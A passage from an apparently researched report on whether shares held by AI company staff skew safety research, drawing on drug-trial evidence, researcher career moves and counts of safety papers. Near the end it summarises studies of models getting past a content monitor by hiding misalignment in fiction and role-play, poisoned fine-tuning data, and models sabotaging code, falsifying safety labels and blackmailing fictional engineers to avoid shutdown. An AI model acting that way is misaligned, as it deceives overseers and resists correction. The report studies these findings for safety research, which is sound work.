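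The evidence on shares in drug research therefore consists mostly of one positive study with a fragile adjustment and one negative study with weak disclosure. It makes an effect of shares plausible, especially since the gap persists among company-funded trials, but it isn't enough to estimate the size of the effect.

### Which drugs companies test, and which they drop

The research so far concerns trials that took place. A company can also shape the evidence by not starting a trial, and this is closer to the question of which safety research gets done.

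Budish, Roin and Williams (2015) studied this in cancer research in *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?*. A trial of a drug for late-stage cancer can be short because patients have a short life expectancy, so researchers can soon see whether the drug extends their lives. Trials for early-stage cancer take longer, and trials of ways to prevent cancer take longer still. But a patent lasts for a fixed term, normally 20 years, which usually starts before the trials do. If the trials take 4 years, the company has up to 16 years to sell the drug without competition, compared with at most 6 if they take 14 years.

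Budish and colleagues found that companies favour shorter research projects. Williams explained in Manufacturing Chemist's *Pharma companies 'underinvest' in long-term cancer research, study finds* that drugs attract more money when companies can finish work on them quickly. One possible cause the researchers give is the fixed patent term, which would affect even a perfectly patient company. The other is short-termism, meaning that companies care too little about distant profits. Shares that staff can soon sell might add to short-termism, as Edmans and colleagues found for chief executives, but the patent term would distort research even if everyone received only a salary.

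AI companies don't depend on patents in the same way, but time matters to them too. A new model may lead the market for only a few months before a rival overtakes it. A safety project that takes three years can't help launch that model, however valuable the project might be to the public. Budish and colleagues examined three remedies for cancer research: subsidies for neglected projects, changes to patents, and measures that stand in for survival so that trials finish sooner. An early warning sign that reliably predicted dangerous behaviour in later models could similarly make long-term safety research more attractive to companies.

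Companies also have to decide when to stop developing a drug. Guedj and Scharfstein (2004), in *Organizational Scope and Investment*, used 235 cancer drugs that entered human trials between 1990 and 2002 to compare large, established drug companies with small ones that had not yet brought a drug to market. The small companies were more likely to move a drug from the first stage of testing to the second. But their drugs then had much less promising results, and were less likely to reach the third stage or win approval. The pattern was stronger among small companies with plenty of cash.

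Guedj and Scharfstein concluded that managers of these small companies were reluctant to abandon their only viable drug. They would have lost their project and perhaps their jobs, whereas a large company could move its staff to another drug.

Guedj and Scharfstein saw this as a conflict between managers and shareholders, because testing a hopeless drug wastes the shareholders' money. A manager who owned more shares might have stopped sooner, so the finding doesn't show that shares are harmful, even though people at small companies often own a lot of them. The comparison suggests that an AI company with a single main product will find it harder to drop a doubtful model than Google would, partly because of jobs and pride as well as the share price.

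Companies still choose which questions to study after a drug is on sale. Merck ran a trial to show that its painkiller Vioxx caused fewer stomach problems than an older drug. According to Oostrom, Merck's chief scientist called it one of the company's "small marketing studies which are intellectually redundant". Someone counting projects by topic would still have recorded it as safety research, because it studied side effects.

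### The death of Jesse Gelsinger

The best-known case of a researcher's shares raising doubts about a trial involved gene therapy. Jesse Gelsinger was 18 and had an inherited liver disease that makes it hard for the body to get rid of ammonia. He controlled it with drugs and a strict diet. In September 1999 he volunteered for a University of Pennsylvania trial testing the safety of a treatment that might one day help babies with a severe form of the disease. He didn't expect it to cure him. Doctors infused a modified virus carrying a working copy of the gene into his liver. He had a massive immune reaction and died four days later.

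James Wilson, who led the university's gene therapy institute, had founded the company Genovo, which paid for part of the institute's research and had rights to sell what that research produced. Wilson owned about 30% of Genovo, and the university had a smaller stake. When another company bought Genovo in 2000, Wilson reportedly received shares worth about $13.5 million.

The Food and Drug Administration, which regulates drugs in the United States, found that Gelsinger's ammonia level had been too high for him to take part under the trial's rules. It also found that the team hadn't promptly reported serious side effects in earlier volunteers, and that the consent form didn't mention that monkeys had died after receiving a similar treatment. In 2005 the institutions and researchers involved settled with the government without admitting wrongdoing.

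Each of these failures kept the trial going, as we would expect if shares had influenced the team, but nobody has shown that they did. Wilson didn't recruit or treat the volunteers, and the doctors who did weren't in the same financial position. He also had reasons to want the trial to succeed that a researcher with no shares in Genovo could have had, including his scientific reputation and the hope of saving children's lives.

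The university knew about Wilson's stake and had accepted it on certain conditions, but that didn't protect the trial's reputation. After Gelsinger died, people who read about the missed warnings also read about the shares, and many suspected that the two were connected. The case helped to prompt stricter US guidance on investigators' shareholdings. An AI company could face the same suspicion if a model caused a disaster after passing tests by people who stood to gain millions from its release, even if those people had done their work honestly.

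### From drug trials to safety tests

Drug makers and AI companies are most alike in that both pay to test their own products, know about bad results before anyone else, and have a say in what the public sees. The evidence on unpublished trials should carry over fairly well to AI, because it depends on these shared conditions and not on anything peculiar to medicine.

But careless work has opposite effects in drug trials and AI safety tests. In most drug trials, the company has to show that its drug beats something else. If staff record symptoms badly or patients forget their pills, a real benefit becomes harder to detect, so the company has a strong reason to run the trial well. That may be why Cochrane found better blinding in company-sponsored studies. In a safety test, the company usually hopes to find no problems. A tester who tries too few questions or gives up too early is more likely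 to report that the model is safe.

Some drug trials share this feature. A non-inferiority trial tries to show that a new drug isn't much worse than an existing one, so sloppy work can help it succeed. Ahn and colleagues found that investigators had financial ties in 95% of the non-inferiority trials they studied, compared with 64% of the trials that tried to show a drug was better. The sample included only about twenty non-inferiority trials, and companies may have more use for them. Such trials would still be a good place to study how shares affect tests where finding nothing is good news.

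Drug trials also face much stronger outside checks than AI safety tests do. Researchers normally choose the main outcome in advance, and a company that wants approval must send detailed results to a regulator. AI companies have more freedom to choose their tests, change them and decide what counts as a pass. If financial interests can distort drug trials despite these checks, they could distort AI safety tests more.

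Most of the drug evidence is about whether products work, while safety research is about whether they do harm. Cochrane found only four papers that compared reports of harm, and their results were too imprecise to show whether sponsorship made a difference. A single trial can also decide whether a small drug company succeeds or fails, so a shareholder on the team could gain or lose a lot from one result. Most individual safety findings would hardly change the value of a company worth more than a trillion dollars.

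To apply Oostrom's method to AI, a company and an outside group could run the same tests on the same model, with both promising in advance to publish everything. If the company's testers found fewer dangers, the gap would be a sponsorship effect. Comparing company testers who hold shares with those who don't would then show how much of the gap came from ownership. Both groups would have to work quickly, because an AI company would probably have replaced the model in the time a trial usually takes to be published. The median trial appears in a journal more than two years after it ends, according to TranspariMED, a group that campaigns for open trial results.

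## Evidence from researchers who move between universities and companies

When an AI researcher leaves a university for a company, she gets a new employer, higher pay and usually her first shares at about the same time. If her work then changes, any of these could be the reason. Studies of such moves are still useful because they follow the same person under two employers and show which people accept a company's offer.

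### The price of being allowed to publish

Companies that forbid their scientists to publish should have to pay them more. This is hard to see by comparing different scientists' salaries, because the most able scientists tend to get both better pay and more freedom. Stern (2004), in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, therefore studied biologists who had received several job offers before accepting one. He compared offers made to the same person, so differences in ability between people couldn't distort the result.

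The example below, with fictional numbers, shows why that matters.

| Scientist | Offers that allow publishing | Offers that forbid it |
|---|---|---|
| More able | Three at $100,000 | One at $120,000 |
| Less able | One at $70,000 | Three at $84,000 |
| Average offer | $92,500 | $93,000 |

Each scientist would have to give up a sixth of her pay to take a job that lets her publish. Average pay differs by only $500 between offers that allow publishing and offers that don't, because the more able scientist gets most of the offers that allow it.

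Stern found that job offers with more scientific freedom came with lower pay. The pattern held when he excluded offers from universities, so the usual gap between university and company salaries doesn't fully explain it.

A market-wide average can hide large differences between people. Sauermann and Roach, in *The Price of Silence*, asked 1,400 junior life scientists for the lowest salary they would accept in several company research jobs that differed only in how freely staff could publish. Some asked for much more money to give up publishing, while others seemed to see publishing as a burden.

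Sauermann and Roach (2014), in *Not all scientists pay to be scientists*, used data on more than 1,900 PhD candidates in science and engineering. Some would refuse to give up publishing at almost any salary, but over a third of those most likely to look for work in industrial research would give it up for no extra pay. According to Harvard Business Review's *Scientists Require Higher Pay If They're Not Allowed to Publish* (2015), the median candidate wanted an 18% higher salary to give it up.

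Candidates wanted more extra pay to give up publishing if they valued recognition from other scientists, hoped to contribute to society, or thought themselves very able. Those who cared more about money wanted less. A company can therefore keep its research secret more cheaply by hiring people who don't mind not publishing, but Sauermann and Roach warn that it may end up with less able staff.

For a safety researcher on $400,000, this 18% price would be $72,000 a year. OpenAI's stock-based pay averaged $1.5 million per employee in 2025, about 20 times as much. If safety researchers resembled the PhD candidates, a grant of that size would be more than enough for most of them to accept a ban on publishing.

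AI safety researchers may not resemble the researchers surveyed. The surveys covered publishing in general, and a researcher willing to keep a training method secret might refuse any sum to keep quiet about a dangerous flaw. A better survey would have safety researchers choose between hypothetical jobs that differ in salary, shares and permission to publish bad news about the company's own models. Their choices would show whether the people who value shares most would also give up that permission for the least money.

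Researchers' preferences can also change what companies allow. In 2016 Apple, which had kept its AI research secret, announced that it would start publishing some of it. SiliconANGLE's *Apple to start publishing its artificial intelligence research* (2016) reports that the aim was to attract and keep talented researchers. A company that attracts people with shares instead may be under less pressure to let them publish. The kind of researchers it attracts would then affect the rules it sets for all of them, and even those who care a lot about publishing would work under stricter rules.

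### Who chooses company work

People who go into industry differ from those who stay in universities even before they receive any shares. Roach and Sauermann surveyed more than 400 PhD students for *A taste for science?* (2010). Those who preferred industry cared less about things like independence and publishing, and more about salary and access to resources. They were also more interested in work close to a finished product.

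Some reasons to join an AI company, such as access to resources, have little to do with money. Someone who studies how large models deceive people needs access to those models, which a university may not be able to provide. She might take the same job even for a much smaller grant of shares.

*Academia or Industry?*, a preliminary draft by Roach and Sauermann (2024), follows more than 3,000 STEM PhD graduates from graduate school into full-time work. The careers they said they wanted as students predicted whether they entered industry or became tenure-track professors, but their ability did not. This is evidence against the idea that industry mostly takes people who failed to get a university post, and it suggests that much of the difference between company and university researchers exists before they start work.

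In AI, companies also seem to attract many of the strongest researchers. Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues (2025), in *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers*, found that young, highly cited researchers at leading institutions were the most likely to move to industry. Schneier on Security's *Academia and the “AI Brain Drain”* describes a statistical model based on nearly seven million papers. In the model, researchers about five years into their careers with some of the most cited work were 100 times more likely to move to industry in the next year than ten-year veterans with average citations. This compares two extremes, so it is weak evidence about a typical researcher.

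Employers also help select who moves. *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers* (Miserocchi, Noray and Wu, 2026) used data on 150,000 computer science researchers to study whether publishing a paper helps someone get hired. Because good researchers may be more likely both to publish and to get hired, the study compared people whose papers a leading AI conference had accepted with similar people whose papers it had rejected. Acceptance raised the chance of moving to a top technology company by 2 to 6 percentage points over the next one to three years.

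Companies therefore respond to visible achievements when they hire. If they respond more strongly to papers that help a model reach the market than to papers that give reasons for delay, their safety teams will lean from the start towards research that helps deployment, even if shares influence nobody. Miserocchi and colleagues' method could test this by checking whether an accepted paper on a filter leads to more company jobs than an accepted paper on a dangerous ability.

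### Papers, patents and pay after the move

The most detailed study of what happens next is *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need*, by Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026). They matched researchers' publications to confidential US Census Bureau records of where people work and what they earn. This let them follow 42,000 AI researchers from 2001 to 2021, including those who stopped publishing and would drop out of a study based only on papers.

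The share of these researchers who worked in industry rose from 48% in 2001 to 68% in 2019, while industry's share of AI papers rose only from 27% to 32%. These figures imply that the average industry researcher published about two fifths as many papers as the average university researcher in 2001, and about a fifth as many in 2019.

To see how moving to industry affects individual researchers, Akcigit and colleagues compared people who left universities for industry between 2004 and 2018 with people who moved from one university to another, matching them by field, age and year. People who change jobs may be restless or ambitious, or may have just had a great success, so comparing two groups of movers controls for whatever they have in common.

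The paper counts in this example are invented to illustrate the actual result of 65%. Suppose researchers in both groups publish three papers a year before they move. Three years afterwards, those at a new university publish four a year and those in industry publish 1.4. The researchers in industry now publish 65% less than they would have if their output had grown like the other group's.

| Outcome | Effect of moving to industry, compared with moving between universities |
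|---|---|
| Chance of publishing any paper in a year | Down 30 percentage points |
| Papers per year | Down 65% |
| Chance of receiving any patent in a year | Up 6 percentage points |
| Patents per year | Up 530% |
| Earnings | Up 63% |

The figure for patents looks more dramatic than it is, because AI researchers at universities rarely patent anything. The fall in papers affects many more people, but the drop of 30 percentage points was only about a third of the earlier rate, so most of those who moved still published something in a typical year. Those papers could show whether the researchers' topics also changed, but Akcigit and colleagues counted papers and patents without sorting them by subject.

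Output in the two groups had followed similar paths before the move, which makes it less likely that the people who chose industry had already begun to lose interest in publishing. They may still have planned to stop and looked for jobs where that would be acceptable.

Akcigit and colleagues suggest that universities are well placed to do long-term research on robustness, alignment and safety, which may get less attention under commercial incentives. Their data don't test this, but it is a reasonable guess and fits the model by Aghion, Dewatripont and Stein, in which companies favour research close to a product.

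### What the pay figures include

The pay gap widened greatly among the highest-paid researchers. The table shows annual earnings in 2015 dollars at the 99th percentile, the level that only one researcher in a hundred exceeds.

| Year | Industry | Universities | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | $595,000 | $301,000 | $294,000 |
| 2021 | $1.94 million | $392,000 | About $1.5 million |

These figures combine salary with the value of shares that vested and options that people exercised during the year, so nobody can use them to work out how much of the growth came from shares. They leave out unexercised options and any later rise in the value of shares that people kept. A share normally counts at its price on the day it vests, so a boom in technology shares would have raised measured pay even if companies had promised staff no more than before.

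Few people in the study could have held millions of dollars in their employer's shares. Between 2011 and 2021, men doing AI research in industry earned about $158,000 a year on average, and women about $113,000. Yet researchers' output changed sharply when they moved, which suggests that a company can change what its researchers produce without giving them a large stake.

The companies in the study also differ from those that matter most for AI safety today. Almost all the growth in moves by researchers under 40 after 2017 came from moves to firms that were at least 20 years old and had at least 1,000 employees. OpenAI was founded in 2015 and Anthropic in 2021, the last year of the data. Staff at large, older companies, like those at Google DeepMind, can often sell vested shares straight away.

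Some university researchers also get money from companies. The proportion of academic AI researchers with more than one job rose from 9.9% in 2001–2016 to 11.5% in 2017–2021, and the true figures are probably higher because the records leave out much freelance consulting. A professor who advises an AI company may own some of its shares. Counting her as having no stake would make the difference between shareholders and other researchers look smaller than it is.

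### Less novel work, or less of it in public

In their 2025 study, Jurowetzki and colleagues found that researchers' work tended to become less novel and have less impact after the researchers moved to industry, so better papers are unlikely to make up for publishing less.

This could be a change in what people publish rather than in what they discover. A researcher might produce ten results a year, two of them very original. A university would let her publish all ten, but a company might keep the two original ones secret because they are worth the most to a competitor. Her published work would then look much less original, although her research hadn't changed. If an AI company similarly held back its two most alarming safety results, outsiders couldn't tell whether its researchers had stopped looking for danger or its managers were withholding the findings.

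*The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)* (Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues, 2021), an earlier study by a partly different team, gives a better idea of the timing. The team matched each researcher who moved to industry with one who stayed outside it, based on field, gender, number of papers and citations. They gave the person who stayed an imaginary moving date after the same number of years and compared how often other scientists cited each of them. Citations rose at first after a move to industry, but the advantage shrank as people spent longer there.

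A gradual decline has several possible causes, and the pattern alone doesn't favour any one of them. Papers a researcher began at her university may keep appearing for a year or two. Large computing resources may give her an early advantage before her employer steers her towards its products. Her shares also vest over the same years, so any effect of ownership could grow as she acquires more of them.

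A company can also intervene directly. Jurowetzki and colleagues begin with the case of Timnit Gebru, who helped lead Google's research on AI ethics. Google dismissed her in December 2020 after a dispute with her managers over a paper on the risks of large language models. It could have done so even if she had owned no shares.

### Scientists who patent but stay at a university

A university normally gives a scientist part of any income from a patent on her work. The patent therefore gives her a financial interest in her research, a little like a shareholder's, without putting her under a corporate manager.

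Azoulay, Ding and Stuart (2009), in *The Impact of Academic Patenting on the Rate, Quality and Direction of (Public) Research Output*, followed 3,862 academic life scientists through their careers. Scientists often patent just after a productive period, so a simple comparison would credit patents with success that came before them. Azoulay et al. therefore estimated how likely each scientist was to patent in a given year, based on her record up to then, and gave more weight to those who did the unexpected, such as someone who patented when her record suggested she wouldn't.

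Patenting increased the number of papers these life scientists published and didn't lower the papers' quality. This is very different from the 65% fall among AI researchers who moved to industry. Life science differs from AI, and a share of patent income may be small, but the contrast suggests that company control over publication explains much more of that fall than financial interest does.

However, the scientists who patented also seemed to shift towards questions of commercial interest. No company told them to. The money may have drawn them, they may have learned more about practical problems, or a promising discovery may have led to both the patent and the new topics. Azoulay and his co-authors couldn't fully separate these explanations.

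A similar shift among safety researchers who own shares wouldn't show up in a count of their papers. It would be especially informative to study university safety researchers who own shares in an AI company, because they have a stake in the company but choose their own projects.

### What departing professors leave behind

A professor who moves to a company also stops teaching. Gofman and Jin (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship*, studied universities that lost AI professors between 2004 and 2018. Students from those universities later founded fewer AI start-ups and raised less money for them. The effect was significant when the university lost tenured professors or specialists in deep learning, the method behind today's leading models.

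Gofman and Jin found evidence against local causes of the effect, such as a declining university losing both its professors and its most ambitious students. They think the most likely explanation is that students learned less about AI. Simon Business School's *AI Brain Drain*, which summarises an early draft of their paper, adds that the effect was strongest among students who enrolled after the professor had left, and larger for PhD students than for master's students or undergraduates.

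If safety research works the same way, each professor who joins a company could reduce the number of people trained to examine AI models independently. The loss would be greatest among PhD students, who are the most likely to become researchers. A professor may train just as many junior colleagues at her new company, but those colleagues would work for the company whose models they test.

Miserocchi and colleagues estimate that researchers' moves to top technology companies lead to about 1,000 fewer public AI papers a year, and 2,000 fewer in other areas of computer science. They don't say how many of these papers would have been about safety.

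Shares contribute to this loss by making company offers larger, but cash offers of equal value might attract the same professors. If so, replacing shares with cash would not help the universities they left.

### Tracking safety researchers

The Census study can't show how safety researchers move. Its list of AI fields includes machine learning, computer vision and data science, but not safety. It also counts every employer outside higher education as "industry". It would therefore record a researcher who left a university for a safety charity as moving to industry, and one who left OpenAI for the same charity as staying in industry.

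To study the effect of shares, researchers would need to separate at least four types of employer: AI companies, universities, nonprofit organisations and government institutes. Nonprofits and government institutes can't pay people in their own shares, so someone who moves to one from an AI company stops receiving new equity, though she may keep the shares she already has.

A study could begin with everyone who published safety research in, say, 2020 to 2023, and find each person's employer in every later year. Public CVs and professional networking profiles would be better sources than later papers, since many people publish less after joining a company. The method would still miss anyone who joined a company before publishing anything.

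The small number of moves would be a problem. With four types of employer, there are twelve kinds of move between them. If the list had 300 people and 10% of them changed type each year, there would be about 30 moves a year, or an average of two or three of each kind. Several years of data might show whether people were generally leaving companies, but not much about specific paths, such as going from a company to a government institute and later returning.

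AI researchers in general return to universities often enough for these moves to be worth studying. In the Census data, about 70% of those who left universities were still in industry five years later, which suggests that a sizeable minority went back. If a safety researcher published few papers that could slow deployment while at a company, and many more after returning to a university, she had probably stayed interested in that work. The company's rules or her financial stake would then explain the difference better than a lasting change in her interests. But she might have returned because she wanted to do that work, so even this evidence would be imperfect.

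### From a change of employer to the effect of shares

Suppose a safety researcher joins a company and stops publishing papers that could slow deployment. She may have moved because she already wanted to work on other topics, her employer may have directed her to other work, or her shares may have influenced what she chose to study. Her list of publications would look the same in each case.

Higher pay can influence a researcher even if it is all cash and she owns no shares. If she could earn $100,000 at a university but earns 63% more at a company, she would lose $63,000 a year if the company dismissed her and she had to go back. That gives her a reason not to annoy her managers.

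None of the studies of movers separates the effect of shares from these other influences. Akcigit and colleagues combined vested shares with salary in one measure of earnings, and Jurowetzki and colleagues said in 2021 that they had no salary data. Comparing people who moved to industry with those who moved between universities accounts for some kinds of selection, but everyone who moved to industry got a new employer as well as new pay.

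Former employees who still hold vested shares could help separate the effect of owning shares from the effect of employer direction. If employer direction had kept a researcher from work that could slow deployment, she should return to that work soon after she leaves, whereas if her shares had kept her from it, she should return only after she sells them. The most useful cases would be those where a lockup or the date of a tender offer determined when she could sell.

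A study could also compare people who joined the same company shortly before and after its share price rose. Suppose two safety researchers each receive shares worth $1 million on the day they join. One joins when the price is $20 and gets 50,000 shares. The other joins a few months later, after a new funding round raises the price to $50, and gets 20,000. At Anthropic's offer price of $83, the first grant would be worth $4.15 million and the second $1.66 million. Both researchers have the same managers and publication rules, and neither could have known exactly how the price would change.

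If researchers with larger share grants consistently chose fewer projects that might delay a release than colleagues with smaller grants did, that would be better evidence about the effect of shares than any study of people who changed employers. Their greater wealth could still hide part of the effect. The comparison would also need many pairs of colleagues, and only the company has the necessary records of their grants and the projects they proposed.

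## What AI companies and universities publish on safety

Outsiders can read the papers an AI company publishes, but they can't see its grant records or the projects its managers turned down. Two studies have sorted hundreds of safety papers by topic. These papers cover only part of what company researchers do, since AI researchers publish much less after they move to industry.

### Eighty papers from three companies

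In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) collected 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. A paper qualified if it was relevant to preventing large-scale accidents or misuse and either appeared on a company's website or had a first author who worked at the company. They put each paper under the topic that fitted it best.

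| Topic | What researchers do | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | Train models on people's judgements of their answers | 31 | 39% |
| Interpretability | Work out what happens inside a model | 19 | 24% |
| Robustness | Make models reliable on unusual or hostile inputs | 10 | 13% |
| Safety evaluations | Test models for dangerous abilities and tendencies | 9 | 11% |
| Power-seeking | Study whether models try to gain resources or control | 3 | 4% |
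| Honesty | Make models report accurately | 3 | 4% |
| Safety by design | Look for kinds of AI that are safer from the start | 2 | 3% |
| Unlearning | Remove dangerous knowledge from a model | 2 | 3% |
| Model organisms | Build misaligned models on purpose, to study them | 1 | 1% |
| Multi-agent safety | Study risks that arise when AI systems interact | 0 | 0% |
| Control | Prevent harm even if a model is misaligned | 0 | 0% |

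A misaligned model is one inclined to act in ways its developer doesn't want. The term "model organism" comes from biology, where researchers study mice to learn about people.

The companies published 31 papers on human feedback, the standard example of research that enables deployment, and nine on safety evaluations, the most likely source of a reason to delay a launch. These counts may not reflect how much the research helps or delays launches. A company can run one good test on every model it builds for years, so the nine papers on testing might affect more launches than the 31 on feedback. A paper on feedback can also give a reason for delay if it exposes a problem that nobody knows how to fix.

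Reclassifying a single paper can greatly change the count in a small category. Delaney and colleagues discuss a 2024 experiment under power-seeking, in which a model tried to rewrite its own reward function, but they note that it overlaps with model organisms. Counting it there instead would have doubled the total for model organisms. Their interpretability figures are also slightly inconsistent, since they list 19 papers in the table but credit Anthropic with 12 out of 17 in the text. Anthropic wrote most of the papers on either total, so interpretability's 24% share may reflect the interests of Anthropic's founders more than anything common to AI companies.

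### Reputation, regulation and usefulness

Because companies don't publish everything, Delaney and colleagues also asked what a company would gain from each kind of research. They considered three incentives:

- Reputation. A company known for safety may find it easier to attract customers and staff, and an accident could damage its name.
- Regulation. Some research helps a company comply with present or future rules.
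- Usefulness. Some research makes the product better as well as safer.

All three favour training on human feedback. It makes a chatbot less likely to insult someone or explain how to commit a crime, which helps with reputation and regulation. Its largest benefit is usefulness, so companies would now want this safety method even if they cared only about sales. A model that has only learned to predict text may follow a question with more questions, while one trained on people's ratings is more likely to answer it.

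The same category includes methods with much less commercial appeal. In "debate", two AI systems criticise each other's arguments and a person picks the winner. This method might one day help people supervise AI that knows more than they do, but it isn't ready for use in products, so Delaney and colleagues expected companies to concentrate on methods that pay off sooner. Aghion and colleagues' economic model of universities and companies implies the same.

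By contrast, companies' incentives mostly discourage research on model organisms. News that a company has built a deceptive AI could alarm the public, even if the company built it to learn how to prevent deception. The results could give lawmakers a reason to regulate. They could also hurt the company in court, because a company that knew about a danger is easier to find negligent than one that never looked. Researchers also learn little about how to make a better product from a small, simple model built to misbehave.

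Regulators increasingly require safety evaluations, which gives companies a reason to develop tests, but also a reason to make them easy to pass. A rise in the number of papers on evaluation could therefore be a good or bad sign for safety.

These three incentives would exist even if a company paid every researcher in cash. So if companies publish the research that these incentives favour, employers directing researchers' work explains it at least as well as shares do. Delaney and colleagues left the values of staff and leaders out of their analysis because it was unclear which topics those values would favour.

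### Companies and universities compared

Judging whether companies are unusual requires comparing their papers with those from other institutions. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compares Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI with six American universities: Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Washington. The study started with 9,439 papers on generative AI (AI that produces text or images) from January 2020 to March 2025. A keyword search and then an AI model picked out 1,178 on safety and reliability, 383 from companies and 795 from universities.

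Many papers have authors at several institutions, so Strauss and colleagues divided the credit. If two of a paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, OpenAI got credit for half a paper. By this count, safety made up a larger share of the companies' papers on generative AI (about a sixth) than of the universities' (about an eighth).

AI companies' safety papers concentrated on alignment (making models behave as people intend) and on testing and evaluation. Most of this work concerned models before release. Universities gave more attention to ethics and bias, such as whether a model treats people differently by race or income.

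Strauss and colleagues also searched all the papers, not only those on safety, for high-stakes uses and for harms that appear after release. These subjects came up in 4% of company papers (67 of 1,527) and 6% of university papers (217 of 3,578). If each paper were an independent draw, a gap this large would arise by chance only about one time in 60, but how they found the papers is a bigger concern than chance.

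The search for high-stakes research used words such as "hospital" and "financial" in titles and abstracts, so it could count a paper on using AI to summarise company accounts even if the paper had nothing to do with harm. Only 26% of the medical papers and 18% of the financial ones were also safety papers. The count also leaves out system cards, the reports that companies publish about new models, which sometimes discuss risks like persuasion. If the search missed 26 relevant company papers and no university ones, that error would explain the whole gap between companies and universities.

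The overall figures also hide opposite differences. The table covers five of the eight subjects in the search.

| Subject | Company papers | University papers | Companies, per 1,000 papers | Universities, per 1,000 papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, including invented facts and coding errors | 24 | 28 | 16 | 8 |
| Medicine | 9 | 53 | 6 | 15 |
| Misinformation | 8 | 53 | 5 | 15 |
| Finance | 9 | 36 | 6 | 10 |
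| Behaviour, such as flattery and persuasion | 6 | 16 | 4 | 4 |

For their size, companies published twice as much as universities on accuracy and about a third as much on misinformation. Inaccurate answers annoy paying customers, while misinformation mostly harms other people. This pattern fits the prediction from economic theory that shareholders will care more about flaws that threaten customers, but a company that granted no shares would have the same priorities. Some of the other differences have ordinary explanations. For example, several of these universities have medical schools.

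The best reason for caution in interpreting the gap is that these subjects came up in only 6% of university papers, though a professor with no product to sell should be free to study harms after release. If commercial interest were the main reason for the neglect, universities would presumably study these harms far more. A shortage of data, which affects anyone outside the companies, seems at least as important.

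Strauss and colleagues suggest two reasons for the companies' focus on models before release: commercial interests, and a view, influential among AI safety researchers, that rare catastrophes are the main worry and the model itself is the source of danger. Someone who holds that view would test models before release regardless of what shares they owned. Those tests can also delay a launch, while research on harms after release comes too late to do so. The companies' focus on early testing is therefore poor evidence that shareholders avoid research that could slow deployment.

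### Company influence on university papers

University researchers often have ties to companies. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch, Wahle and colleagues, 2025) examined about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences. Between 2018 and 2022, about 10% acknowledged funding from a company. That is a minimum, because authors don't always name their funders. The paper also cites an earlier finding that 59% of papers on ethics and society in top AI journals had at least one author with financial ties to a large technology company.

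Working with companies may influence university research as much as money does. In *Towards Industrial Convergence*, Houssard (2025) compared the papers and code of university, company and mixed teams. University teams still worked differently from companies, but mixed teams leaned towards the companies' questions and habits. Strauss and colleagues divide the credit for mixed papers, so they count some research on companies' questions as university work.

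Both kinds of tie would make companies and universities look more alike than they would if they were independent of each other. The true effect of working for a company could therefore be larger than the gap of two percentage points. A cleaner comparison would limit the university papers to those with no company funding, no company co-authors and no authors who own shares in an AI company, but there may be few such papers on topics that are expensive to study.

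### Testing a forecast from 2024

Delaney and colleagues used their three incentives to forecast that companies would neglect model organisms, multi-agent safety and safety by design, and warned that these areas might progress slowly without outside money or effort. They qualified the forecast for two of the three, because Anthropic had pioneered model organisms and might continue with them, and multi-agent safety would become more relevant as companies built AI agents that act on their own.

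The forecast did badly on model organisms. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (October 2026) told Anthropic's Claude to write training data that would both make a small research model misaligned and get past a monitor that screens for harmful material. Claude could practise against the monitor, and with enough attempts it succeeded, mostly by hiding the bad behaviour in fiction and role-play. The paper lists no employers for its authors, but it was published on Anthropic's blog and describes the monitor as similar to those "we use in production".

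Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* has more examples. Of the 39 posts it lists from March 2025 to March 2026, seven (18%) are about models that were deliberately made misaligned. One introduces a collection of 56 models with hidden behaviours, which researchers can use to test their inspection methods. The 18% isn't directly comparable with the 1% from 2024, because it comes from a single team at one company and includes short posts as well as papers. Still, seven posts in 13 months is a lot more than one paper from three companies in 31 months.

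Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect* that adding clean examples to harmful training data can make a model behave worse. In one test, a model trained only on harmful examples misbehaved about 7% of the time, roughly as often as an untrained one. When four fifths of the examples were clean, the rate rose to 16% if the model was given the instruction that had accompanied the harmful ones. The team came from Anthropic, the research group Truthful AI and several universities and institutes.

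OpenAI has also worked on the subject. Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues (2026) followed up a discovery that training a model to write insecure code can make it malicious in unrelated conversations. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, they produced the same effect in several other ways. The conference listing doesn't give their affiliations.

The forecast seems to have failed because misaligned models proved useful to companies. In January 2026, Anthropic (2026) used some to test its pre-release inspection of models. A person working with an automated auditor examined three models trained to sabotage the company and two harmless ones, and identified all five correctly. The test was easy because the sabotaging models had not learned to hide what they were doing. A company that can show its inspection works has a better case for releasing its next model, so this research is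 partly deployment-enabling.

Fear of bad publicity also deterred publication less than expected. In July 2026, Anthropic (2026) reported simulations in which leading models, including its own, sabotaged code, helped with fraud and falsified safety labels. It tested models from six companies, so the results didn't put it at much of a disadvantage. Such findings can also lead to improvements. In an earlier study, models blackmailed fictional engineers to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) later used the same kind of scenario to study how well safety training carries over to new situations.

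### Teams of AI agents

Delaney and colleagues' count for multi-agent safety was zero in 2024, though they pointed out that this understated the work under way. Google DeepMind had built Melting Pot, a set of tests for cooperation between AI systems, but the search missed it partly because the title contained none of the keywords.

Companies published much more in 2026. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, gave 12 business tasks to teams of AI agents and to single agents. The teams were better at reaching business goals but worse at following ethical rules. Team members concentrated on their own part of the task and overlooked rules that applied to the whole. Shen and Zhu worked at Anthropic.

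Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, then looked for the cause. In one task, agents had to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The experiment forced a choice between safety and cost:

- The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases, and a missed case was fatal.
- It was also supposed to keep the average cost to $1,000 a patient. Treating someone cost $4,000 and sending them home cost $500.
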